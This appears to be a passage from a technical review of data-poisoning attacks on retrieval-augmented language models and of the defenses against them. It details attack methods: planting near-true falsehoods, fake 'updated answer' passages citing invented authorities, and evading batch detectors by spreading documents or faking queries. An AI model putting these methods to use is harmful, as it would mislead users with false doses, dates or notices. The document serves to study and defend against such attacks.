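Retrieved passages may agree because an attacker planted them or because honest sources agree, and a filter has to treat them as one or the other. When Li and colleagues reran SeCon-RAG, it split the retrieved passages into two clusters and kept the more coherent one, which was often the attacker's. The attack success rate was 40.7%, compared with 15.3% for CoordGuard on the same questions.

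That rule differs from the published method. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats a tight cluster as suspicious, as TrustRAG does. It also uses a language model to extract the people, things and relationships mentioned in each document and compare them with those in ten documents the researchers had verified. It removes a document only if both the clustering test and this comparison flag it. In a second stage, the model checks whether each remaining document fits the question, the other documents and its own knowledge.

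The rerun is therefore good evidence against keeping the most coherent cluster, but weaker evidence about SeCon-RAG as designed. Chen and colleagues' results are a better guide to how the published method handles varied passages. The second stage seems to matter more than the first-stage filter. When Mistral-12B was given only planted passages on HotpotQA, ASR was 8% for the full system, 25% without the first stage and 56% without the second.

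Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, look for influence on the answer instead of similarity. They argue that if a few planted passages override many genuine ones, the planted passages must differ detectably from the rest. Their filter uses attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes, and removes passages that receive an unusually large share. Attacks designed to spread attention more evenly still succeeded up to 35% of the time.

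The argument applies only when planted passages are a minority, as Choudhary and colleagues state. It is also weaker when few genuine passages contain the answer. If only one of ten pages gives the bridge's opening date, a model that answers correctly should draw heavily on that page, and the filter could mistake it for a planted one.

### Screening documents on arrival

A defender could instead try to stop planted documents from entering the collection. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026) describes a limit of this approach for filters whose only inputs are the embeddings of a newly uploaded batch and a fixed set of reference questions.

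The difficulty is that a batch of ten documents about one obscure bridge could come from an attacker or from a local historian. For any such filter, the paper proves that

share of attacks caught − share of legitimate batches flagged ≤ TV.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between how often any pattern occurs in attack batches and how often it occurs in legitimate ones. It is 0 if the two kinds of batch are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Being flagged by the filter is itself a pattern, so the rates at which the filter flags attack batches and legitimate ones can differ by at most TV. If TV is 0.03 and the filter is allowed to flag 1% of legitimate batches, it can catch at most 4% of attacks.

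The attacker aims to make TV small. In the experiments, a filter for bursts of similar documents caught every tightly packed batch, but it missed documents that the attacker had spread out, and these still ranked in the top ten. A second filter, which looked for documents relevant to the same reference questions, cut the attacker's documents to about 4.5 of the top ten. Raising the false alarm rate to as much as 10% of legitimate batches did not reduce that number further.

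The researchers also trained a classifier on thousands of batches. It separated attacks perfectly from ordinary topic uploads, but did no better than chance when the legitimate uploads occupied the same sparsely covered regions as the attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate on a mixture of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

The inequality is certain, but the claim that TV is close to zero rests on these experiments, and a classifier's failure does not prove that no better one exists. The researchers also created the matched legitimate uploads by moving real groups of documents to new positions in the embedding space, so how much the result matters in practice depends on how often real users upload such material. The limit does not apply to filters that read the text and check its claims, or that consider who uploaded it.

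It also does not apply after retrieval, when a defender can see which questions people ask. The paper's second detector flags a cluster of recently added documents if it is retrieved for very few different questions. Genuine new material on a topic tends to answer many questions, while the planted batch was retrieved only for its target. This detector caught all 300 attacks with a 1% false-positive rate.

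An attacker who knows about the detector could evade it by choosing a popular question, spreading the planted documents over several questions, adding them slowly enough that they no longer look recent, or submitting fake questions to simulate demand. The paper describes these methods but does not test them.

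## Experiments with falsehoods close to what the model believes

An attacker has to choose a wrong answer as well as the wording of the planted passages. In most of the experiments described so far, that answer only had to be plausible and could be far from the truth. An attacker can instead choose a near-prior falsehood, which is close to the answer the model would give without retrieval, such as 1933 for the Varnholt Bridge when the model's own answer is 1931.

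### Why a check against memory works like a distance test

A system that compares passages with the model's memory must tolerate some differences, because sources round numbers, define things differently and report changes that happened after training. A check that rejected every difference would also reject the corrections that make retrieval worthwhile. TRIS therefore drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts the model's own answer.

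The tolerance should also depend on the model's confidence. For example, a simplified defense could divide the gap between the planted value and the model's own value by the model's uncertainty, and reject the passage if the result exceeds 3. If the model's own value is 1931 with an uncertainty of four years, 1933 scores 0.5 and passes, while 1958 scores 6.75 and fails. If the uncertainty is 20 years, 1958 scores only 1.35 and also passes. Astute RAG, TrustRAG and TRIS do not calculate such a score, since the language model judges the passage as it processes the text. But experiments show that both the size of the gap and the model's confidence affect which false values models adopt.

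This kind of judgment stops many ordinary attacks. According to *DisarmRAG* (2025), system prompts that told models to scrutinize retrieved text cut the average success rate of earlier poisoning attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%, because the models weighed the text against their own knowledge. Attackers whose falsehoods are rejected as implausible have good reason to choose more plausible ones.

### ClashEval

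Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured the effect of distance directly. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answer by graded amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. For names, they made slight, significant or comical changes, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

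Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama-3, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) answered each question with and without the document. All six are now outdated, but researchers still use the benchmark.

Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 61% of cases, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

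The model's confidence in its own answer also mattered. Wu and colleagues measured it by the probability the model assigned to that answer, for models where this probability is available. When it was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Its answers with the altered documents were:

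| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (reference) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model accepted 45 mg and rejected 300 mg, consistent with the distance effect. However, it also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is, by both difference and ratio. The distance effect therefore has exceptions, and an attacker who knows the model's answer still can't be sure which nearby values the model will accept. The model also needs some tolerance, because the same tolerance that led it to accept 45 mg allowed the document to correct its mistake.

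Other examples follow the same tendency. GPT-4o's prior answer for the year a congressman became chairman of a committee was 1975, while the reference answer was 1976. The model accepted 1965 from an altered document but rejected 1899 and 2053. It also accepted Sevastopol in place of Simferopol as a man's birthplace, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis".

ClashEval changed numbers by at least 20% and dates by more than a decade, so its results give little direct evidence about errors as small as 1933 versus 1931. In the main experiment, the model also read only one document, so no other page could contradict it. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o's rate of following the false one fell from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's fell from 29% to 24%.

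Wu and colleagues also tried a correction based on confidence. The system compared the probabilities the model gave its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the fact that documents generally make models more confident, and kept the answer with the higher adjusted probability. In cases where either the document or the model's memory was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. However, the model also wrongly kept its answer from memory more often, in about 9% of cases instead of 2%. Wu and colleagues do not break these results down by distance from the model's belief, so they do not show whether the correction helps against close falsehoods.

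### The distance effect in later models

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, repeated the test on later models. The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer after reading a passage with a false year:

| Model | 20 years off | 60 years off | 100 years off | 200 years off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 27% | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 38% | 57% | 62% |
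| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 8% | 7% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 5% | 13% | 12% | 15% |

From memory alone, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 50% of the questions correctly in both the 20-year and 200-year groups. The passages in the 20-year group, which had the closest false dates, cut its accuracy roughly in half. With the passages in the 200-year group, its accuracy rose to 64%, possibly because the rest of each passage was accurate and gave the model useful clues. Each group had only about 60 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

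Llama 3.3-70B did badly against falsehoods at every distance from the truth, so an attacker has little reason to stay close to it. Some small models also do badly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. The models repeated the planted name or fact in 59.6% of the answers and gave the correct one from memory in only 4.3%.

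More deliberation can make close falsehoods harder to reject. Zhou, Wu and colleagues had one copy of a model defend the passage, a second defend the remembered answer and a third judge the debate. When the passage was 20 years off, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right on 47% of the questions after one round and 3% after five. When the passage was 200 years off, the figure fell only from 57% to 47%. The researchers suggest that judges overlook small inconsistencies when reconciling the two sides.

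The paper's own method withholds the passage from the debater who defends the remembered answer. If the judge finds the passage unreasonable, the system uses the remembered answer if the model was confident in it, and otherwise abstains. With Claude Haiku 3.5, this raised accuracy from 8% to 56% when the passage was off by 20 years, but lowered accuracy with correct passages from 99.7% to 95.3%. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from 27% to 33%.

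Later studies vary plausibility instead of numerical distance. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer from memory and ignore a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. For example, if a model's answer from memory was that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the implausible one was a dance party.

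This is strong evidence that a fairly recent model can still be misled when the contradiction is believable. It is weaker evidence about falsehoods close to what the model believes, because "the pull of gravity" is not a slight alteration of "a boulder". The plausible passages also came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so some of them may have been reasonable to believe.

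In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and generated documents supporting a wrong answer to each. They then asked the models to use the documents in practical tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models almost always told the user about the conflict when the false evidence was least plausible, but only about 25% of the time when it was most plausible.

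In a separate multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. A defense that relies on the model to report disagreement could therefore miss conflicts the model has detected.

Luo and colleagues excluded wrong answers that were only numerical errors, so their results do not cover altered doses or dates. The tested models also produced the plausibility scores. A model that misses an error will probably rate the document as plausible and also fail to flag it, so some of the relationship between plausibility and missed errors is unsurprising.

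In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) used false passages written to differ subtly from the truth. Of 100 questions related to common misconceptions, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly from memory. After reading three false passages, it got 42 of those 74 wrong (56.8%). The corresponding rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 56.3%.

However, GPT-4o also got 28 of the 74 wrong after reading three ordinary Wikipedia passages, possibly because some of them were incomplete. The false passages therefore added about 19 percentage points to GPT-4o's error rate and about 15 to Llama's. Yigit-Sert did not test cruder falsehoods, so the study cannot show whether subtlety helped.

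### Why contradiction detectors miss small differences

ReliabilityRAG compares passages with one another instead of with the model's memory, but it also has to decide what counts as a contradiction. Consider these two answers about an invented drug:

- "The maximum daily dose is 30 mg."
- "The maximum daily dose is 33 mg."

They differ in one digit, and everything else about them suggests agreement. A detector that judges overall meaning may treat them as compatible.

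A falsehood close to what the model believes therefore makes the detector more likely to miss a contradiction between an honest answer and a malicious one. ReliabilityRAG's theorem requires this miss rate to stay somewhat under 23% when eight of ten passages are honest. Shen and colleagues report that their detector is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These figures cover agreement and neutral pairs as well as contradictions, so the 30% error rate on the harder test is not the miss rate for planted answers, but it suggests that the required rate may be hard to meet when an attacker chooses the pairs.

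Suppose the eight honest passages all give 30 mg and one planted passage gives 33 mg. The planted passage can join all eight only if the detector misses every contradiction. If it misses each one independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of missing all eight is about three in a million. With a miss rate of 80%, the chance is 17%. But if the honest answers use the same words, the detector makes the same comparison eight times and gets the same result, so the chance is 80%.

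A more sensitive detector would report more false contradictions between honest answers. One honest page might give the dose as "30 mg a day", another as "10 mg three times a day" and a third as "about 30 mg". A detector that flags every apparent difference could split these pages into conflicting groups, and the theorem holds only when there are very few such errors.

Shen and colleagues justify relying on the detector by assuming that an attacker wants a distinct outcome, such as promoting a product, so the planted answer must differ clearly from the honest ones. That is reasonable for product recommendations but less so for a dose, where the attacker may want only a small change. Even if a planted passage gets past the detector, it may not change the answer. Given one page that lists the dose as 33 mg and eight that list it as 30 mg, the model would probably answer 30 mg. The risk is greater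 when several planted pages get through or few honest pages mention the dose.

A simple vote avoids this problem because it counts 30 mg and 33 mg as different answers. *RAGShield* (2026) argues that RobustRAG cannot distinguish $15,000 from $15,500 in otherwise identical passages. This seems too strong for RobustRAG's keyword version, which counts each number separately. The objection applies better to TrustRAG's clustering, which relies largely on embeddings that may hardly change when one figure in a long passage changes.

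Experiments with altered text show that detection depends heavily on having the true value available for comparison. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious phrases, unusual passages and contradictions within and between documents. In tests with 15 poisoned cases per attack, it caught all the injected instructions, three of the subtle changes and none of the swapped names or numbers. Some altered documents may never have reached the detector, because the results include cases where the search did not retrieve them.

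In a smaller collection of secure-coding rules, the same detector caught 7 of 12 swaps, because the changed values conflicted with other rules. It also raised 17 false alarms on 68 clean cases.

Strong language models compare two numbers much better when both are in the prompt. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changed the numbers in claims and gave models the altered claims along with evidence from fact-checkers. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the claims with a false approximation, such as "about 1,200 dollars" for 1,025, and 89% of those with a random number of the same length. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95% and 97%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rejected only 68% of the false approximations and 79% of the random numbers.

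GPT-5 was also skeptical of true claims, accepting only 76% of the originals. Still, the results suggest that a better detector could find many small differences between pages. It would then have to decide which page was right, and if no legitimate page gave the number, it would have only the model's memory to compare with.

### What the attacker gives up by staying close

A falsehood closer to the truth is more likely to get through but usually does less damage. The attacker's expected gain is

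probability of acceptance × damage if accepted.

The following numbers are invented. The true maximum dose of a drug is 30 mg, and the model's memory contains this correct value. The check compares passages with that memory. The damage from each false dose is on an arbitrary scale.

| Planted dose | Damage if accepted | Accepted without check | Accepted with check | Expected damage without check | Expected damage with check |
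|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 mg | 1 | 70% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 45 mg | 5 | 50% | 30% | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 60 mg | 10 | 35% | 5% | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 mg | 20 | 5% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Without the check, the attacker does best with 60 mg. If researchers tested the check only against that dose, they would conclude that it cut expected damage by 86%, from 3.5 to 0.5. An adaptive attacker would switch to 45 mg and still cause expected damage of 1.5, so the true reduction is 57%. The check is still useful because it forces the attacker to accept a smaller error, but a test with a fixed target answer overstates its benefit.

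The calculation changes when damage does not grow with distance. Suppose applications for a grant close on March 31 and the planted page says April 1. An applicant who believes April 1 misses the deadline just as surely as one who believes June 30. If the damage is 10 either way, the nearer date is always the better choice for the attacker. If the model accepted April 1 at the same rates as 33 mg, the expected damage would be 7.0 without the check and 6.5 with it.

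Small errors can therefore matter a great deal in deadlines, legal or tax thresholds, and doses of drugs with a narrow safety margin. They can also matter in version numbers, since a security flaw may be present in version 4.2.1 of a program and fixed in 4.2.2. Changing a single character in a web address, account number or software package name can send the user to the attacker.

For many other questions, a falsehood close to what the model believes gains the attacker little. Few people would be harmed by believing that a bridge opened in 1933 instead of 1931. An attacker who wants the model to name the wrong election winner, accuse a company of fraud or recommend a particular product often has no intermediate answer to use, and so has to contradict the model's belief outright and supply persuasive false evidence.

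The standard attack success rate does not reflect these differences because it counts 33 mg and 300 mg as equal successes. It can also exaggerate the effect of close target answers, which a model may give by mistake without any attack. GPT-4o's answer from memory was off by one year in the committee example, so an attacker who planted 1975 would have appeared to succeed without influencing the answer.

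### Natural errors and attackers who aim for closeness

ClashEval and its rerun altered documents by amounts chosen in advance. This is a good way to study the kinds of errors that occur in real documents, but the alterations did not adapt to the model or to a defense. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) used similar fixed rules, such as changing "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles". Giri and colleagues also swapped numbers according to rules.

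Attackers who do optimize have mostly pursued other goals. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly rewrites a planted document to raise a score that combines how well the document matches likely questions and how often it misleads a stand-in model. Neither part measures how close the false claim is to the truth. In *Confundo* (2026), the attacker chooses the wrong answer first, and a trained model then writes text to support it. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) spreads a false claim over several documents so that none looks suspicious alone. This makes the documents harder to detect but does not bring the claim closer to what the model believes.

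There appear to be no published experiments in which an attacker optimizes a false answer for closeness to the model's prior and tests it against a defense that checks that prior. The danger of such an attack is an inference from the distance effect, which several studies support, and from the tolerance such defenses need.

Munir and colleagues came close to specifying the missing test when they described, but did not test, their best-informed attacker, who would know enough about TRIS to choose a falsehood just inside its limit. If the model is publicly available, a real attacker might obtain its closed-book answer by asking it the question without retrieval. They would still have to find out how much error the defense tolerates, and the olanzapine example suggests that this can depend on whether the number is raised or lowered.

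## Experiments with single passages that argue the model out of its belief

An attacker can push the model toward an answer far from its belief with a single page, even when honest pages outnumber it, if that page gives a reason to think the remembered answer is out of date. For the Varnholt Bridge, the attacker might accept that reference books have always given 1931 as the opening date, then describe newly found papers that date it to 1958. The model can adopt 1958 without treating its training as mistaken, since the supposed discovery came later. A defense that allows genuine corrections, as TRIS does, may let such a passage through.

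### Claimed consensus inside one passage

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) tested an attack that plants one such passage per question. A language model writes a passage that states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturn it, and names authorities (15 by default) that supposedly now agree on the target answer. The attacker then shows the passage to a language model and revises it up to twice if the model does not give the target answer.

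The researchers compared this with PoisonedRAG and two other attacks, each limited to one passage. CorruptRAG-AK labels the true answer outdated, and AuthChain supports the false one with a chain of evidence and an authority. The ranges below cover four small models:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
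| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

All three attacks that give the model a reason to change its answer did much better than PoisonedRAG, but the ranking among those three is less certain. When Lu and colleagues reran ToxicRAG with nominally the same settings to compare retrievers, Llama-3-8B gave the target answer to 71% of the Natural Questions items instead of 88%. That difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over any of its closest rivals. The collections were also tiny, with about 120 genuine passages and 100 planted ones for Natural Questions, so the model had little genuine evidence against the attack.

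A voting defense counts the passage once, however many authorities it names. A model that reads all the passages together might treat the list as independent confirmation. The experiment does not settle whether this happens, because although changing the number of authorities from five to 25 made little difference, no version left them out entirely. Lu and colleagues did not test any defenses.

### Logic hijacking

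In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on full collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it relies on and what it cannot verify. The attacker then writes a passage, 40 words long on average, that accepts the old answer as the historical record and reports a documented correction. Other language models test the drafts offline, so only the final version enters the collection. Each passage has the target question as its title, which probably helps explain why at least 97% reached the top five search results.

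With Llama-3.1-8B and 100 targets per dataset, the success rates were:

| Defense | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| InstructRAG, in which the model explains how the passages support its answer | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Rewording the retrieved passages | 63% | 77% | 39% |
| RobustRAG-style isolation | 43% | 39% | 20% |
| Astute RAG | 30% | 46% | 21% |

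Astute RAG, which consults the model's memory, helped considerably, but the attack still succeeded against it two to four times as often as a single PoisonedRAG passage did (15%, 11% and 7%). An elaborate story may not be necessary, since CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more often than the new attack against Astute RAG on two of the three datasets.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the passage's treatment of the old answer and whether it gave a reason for the change. These are the success rates on Natural Questions without a defense:

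| Treatment of the old answer | With a reason | Without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as formerly correct | 82% | 65% |
| Denies it | 73% | 64% |
| Does not mention it | 60% | 55% |

Passages that stated a claim without a reason succeeded more than half the time. Giving a reason helped most when the passage also accepted the old answer. Passages that accepted that answer succeeded 82% of the time, against 73% for those that denied it, but in a sample of 100 this difference could be chance. The six preliminary questions raised success by nine points on Natural Questions and five on HotpotQA and lowered it by one on MS-MARCO, and these differences could also be chance.

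The attack also worked on larger open models. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 74% of the time against Llama-3-70B, 58% against Gemma-4-12B and 52% against Phi-4-14B. Zhao and colleagues report no results for the leading commercial models.

### How one passage wins a vote

Isolation should weaken this attack, because a convincing story can affect only the vote from the passage that contains it. One vote can still be enough, since RobustRAG lowers its threshold when few passages yield an answer.

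Suppose the system retrieves five passages, one of which is planted and gives 1958. With the settings α = 0.3 and β = 3, the outcome depends on how many of the four honest passages give 1931, if the rest yield no answer:

| Honest passages giving 1931 | Votes needed | Dates on the keyword list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1958 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1931 and 1958 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1931 and 1958 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1931 |
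| 4 | 1.5 | 1931 |

The planted date wins outright if no honest passage gives the year, and it stays on the list unless at least three do. If pages are useful as often as Shen and colleagues measured for Natural Questions, only one or two in five would give the answer.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many honest passages yielded an answer, so it is unclear how many of their successes happened this way. Their comparison with other attacks suggests that isolation removes most of the benefit of a good story. On Natural Questions, the new attack led CorruptRAG-AK 82% to 65% without a defense but trailed it 43% to 48% under isolation. The researchers did not measure how isolation affected accuracy without an attack.

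### Evidence refined over several rounds

A passage can also change a model's judgment by supplying evidence that is hard to disprove. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Facade of Truth*, outside RAG and without honest passages to compete with the evidence. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions. It then wrote three pieces of evidence for each claim by playing three roles. A planner wrote first drafts, a reviewer judged whether each draft seemed authentic, and a refiner rewrote it to address the reviewer's objections. The reviewer and refiner repeated their steps for up to five rounds.

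The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). GPT-5's average scores were:

| Evidence supplied | Overt falsehoods | Partly accurate claims | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First drafts | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The first drafts hardly helped and sometimes made GPT-5 more skeptical. Most of the effect came from the first round of refinement. Over three rounds, the average text grew from 23 to 51 words, the share of texts with a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share naming one of five major news organizations rose from 1% to 27%. Such details make a text look verifiable, but the models had nothing to check them against in the test.

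The method also worked on 250 real pieces of misinformation from 16 datasets. GPT-5's average score rose from 1.65 without evidence to 3.14 after five rounds. The share it rated 3 or lower, which the researchers counted as correct, fell from 96% to 54%.

These scores overstate the danger to a RAG system that also retrieves honest pages. The models were asked to judge each claim on the supplied evidence, all of which favored it. GPT-5 may also have had little prior knowledge of some of the news stories. The overt falsehoods are the closest test of whether a model can be argued out of a firm belief, and their average score was below the midpoint.

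Wan and colleagues propose a defense called Deceptive Intent Shielding, in which another model analyzes what each piece of evidence is meant to make the reader believe and writes a warning that the system puts before that evidence. For subtle distortions after three rounds, the defense lowered GPT-5's score from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have made it easier for that model to recognize.

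The analyzing model's instructions call for a warning whenever evidence implies that the claim is true, even when the claim is true and the evidence is genuine. Wan and colleagues report results only for false claims, so the lower scores could reflect a general distrust of evidence.

### Warnings, beliefs and actions

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on both false and genuine information. They wrote 196 false notices about payments, login details, schedules and similar matters, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. Five models rated the notices from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools.

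A simple warning about misinformation cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the model's correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. For Llama-3.1-8B, harmful actions fell from 75% to 53% and correct ones from 96% to 78%. The warnings improved the models' ability to tell false notices from genuine ones, but part of the protection came from the models acting less often on all notices. Wan and colleagues' shielding also needs to be tested with true claims.

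The experiment also shows that a low belief score does not reliably prevent harmful action. Depending on the model, 27% to 99% of the false notices it had rated 3 or lower still led to harmful actions. Gemini gave false notices about schedules, locations and procedures an average rating of only 1.70, yet acted on 48% of them. The models acted partly because the user had asked them to. When the user instead forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level.

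Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when models were not first asked to rate the credibility of their sources. A RAG system normally answers without such a rating, so experiments that begin with a credibility question may make models look more careful than they are in ordinary use.

### Genuine updates make the same argument

In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. A model trained before the ruling would have learned the old doctrine. An accurate page about the change would describe that doctrine, report the ruling that ended it and cite an authority. A fake update has the same structure, and both pages contradict what the model learned.

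Rejecting such contradictions can also block legitimate updates. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a check against the model's existing knowledge blocked about three quarters of them. The experiment used models that keep learning from a stream of claims, not RAG, but the dilemma is the same.

Checking whether a page dwells on the old answer would be a weak test for attacks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that new information rarely explicitly states what it replaces, so a page that does might deserve extra scrutiny. But official corrections and withdrawn medical guidelines often mention the old position, and an attacker can leave it out. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, passages that gave a reason without mentioning the old answer still succeeded 60% of the time.

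### Dated sources and checks on authorities

A system could judge an update by its source instead of the explanation it gives. Publication dates are the easiest information to add, but Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that models use them poorly. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without retrieval.

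Four open models received the same old document in 50 of the cases, and changing only the date the question was asked had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of the 50 cases. A ranking method that accounted for recency reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

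These methods address old documents that look current. A fake update really is new, so an accurate timestamp would not expose it, and a preference for newer pages could raise its ranking. An attacker can also state when the old answer supposedly stopped applying, which is the kind of information the larger models readily followed. Ahmed and colleagues did not test false versions of such statements.

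Checking the cited authority is more promising. If a page attributes the new bridge date to a national archive, the system could look for the correction in the archive's own catalog. Zhao and colleagues recommend that systems require several sources before overturning a well-established fact, and that they use cryptographic signatures to verify where a document came from. They tested neither measure, and Lu and colleagues also leave source checks to future work.

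The closest evidence comes from *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, whose system could accept a contradictory claim if a trusted source stated the same value. When trusted sources covered every claim, the system learned 98% of legitimate updates but believed 11% of lies about facts it knew. When they covered half the claims, it learned 62% of updates and believed 9% of those lies. When 30% of the sourced updates came with an out-of-date source that still gave the old value, the share learned fell from 63% to 48%, although the system believed no lies. The researchers conclude that the method's safety depends on how hard its sources are to forge.

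Many RAG systems would need new infrastructure to apply such a check. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that current vector databases, which store passages for similarity search, carry little information about trust. To use a source's identity as evidence, a system would have to keep that identity attached to each passage from the document's arrival until the model writes its answer.

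## Questions the model cannot answer from memory

An attacker who chooses which questions to attack can pick ones the model never learned to answer, such as when the Varnholt Bridge opened. A defense that relies on the model's memory then has no remembered answer to compare the planted pages with.

### The limit set by closed-book accuracy

If planted passages fill the entire top-k, the right answer can come only from the model's memory. Apart from lucky guesses, the system then cannot answer more questions correctly than the model does closed-book. If some genuine passages remain, memory still helps only with questions the model can already answer, and correct answers to the rest must come from the genuine passages.

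The limit applies to the rate of correct answers, not to the attack success rate (ASR). A model that wrongly remembers a date as 1913 may reject a planted date of 1958 because it conflicts with that memory. This counts as a failed attack, but the user still gets a wrong date.

The measured strength of a memory-based defense therefore depends heavily on the test questions. Suppose a hypothetical defense lets the attacker's target answer through on 5% of the questions the model knows and 50% of those it does not. Its attack success rate is about 16% if the model knows 75% of the test questions, and 43% if the model knows 15.5%. An attacker who picks only questions the model does not know succeeds 50% of the time, regardless of the published average.

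### Two tests on Natural Questions

In the TrustRAG paper by Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a closed-book accuracy of 38% on HotpotQA, 70% on Natural Questions and 75% on MS-MARCO. In Li and colleagues' study of coordinated poisoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 15.5% on Natural Questions.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose their questions. Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions for each retrieval seed and calculated closed-book accuracy over the 3,764 cases in which a planted passage reached the model. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs. Their timing results cover 100 questions per dataset and their scores are whole percentages, so each test set probably had 100 questions. In a random sample of that size, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance alone cannot explain the gap.

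Scoring may also contribute. Li and colleagues asked for an answer of a few words without an explanation, and counted it as correct if it contained the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues do not describe how they matched answers. If they accepted longer answers, those were more likely to include the right words. The models also differ, although they are similar in size. The published details are not enough to separate these causes.

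The TrustRAG test sets also differ in how much the model needed the documents. This table gives accuracy without documents, then with ordinary retrieval and no attack:

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% → 71% | 38% → 71% | 75% → 79% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 70% → 69% | 57% → 78% | 70% → 82% |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 76% | 64% → 82% | 80% → 81% |

Retrieval made almost no difference to accuracy on Natural Questions, so a system that ignored every document would have scored about as well as ordinary RAG, and planted passages could not have affected it. High accuracy under attack on this set is therefore weak evidence that a defense preserves the benefits of retrieval. HotpotQA is a better test because retrieved documents raised accuracy there by 18 to 33 points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, retrieved documents more than doubled accuracy.

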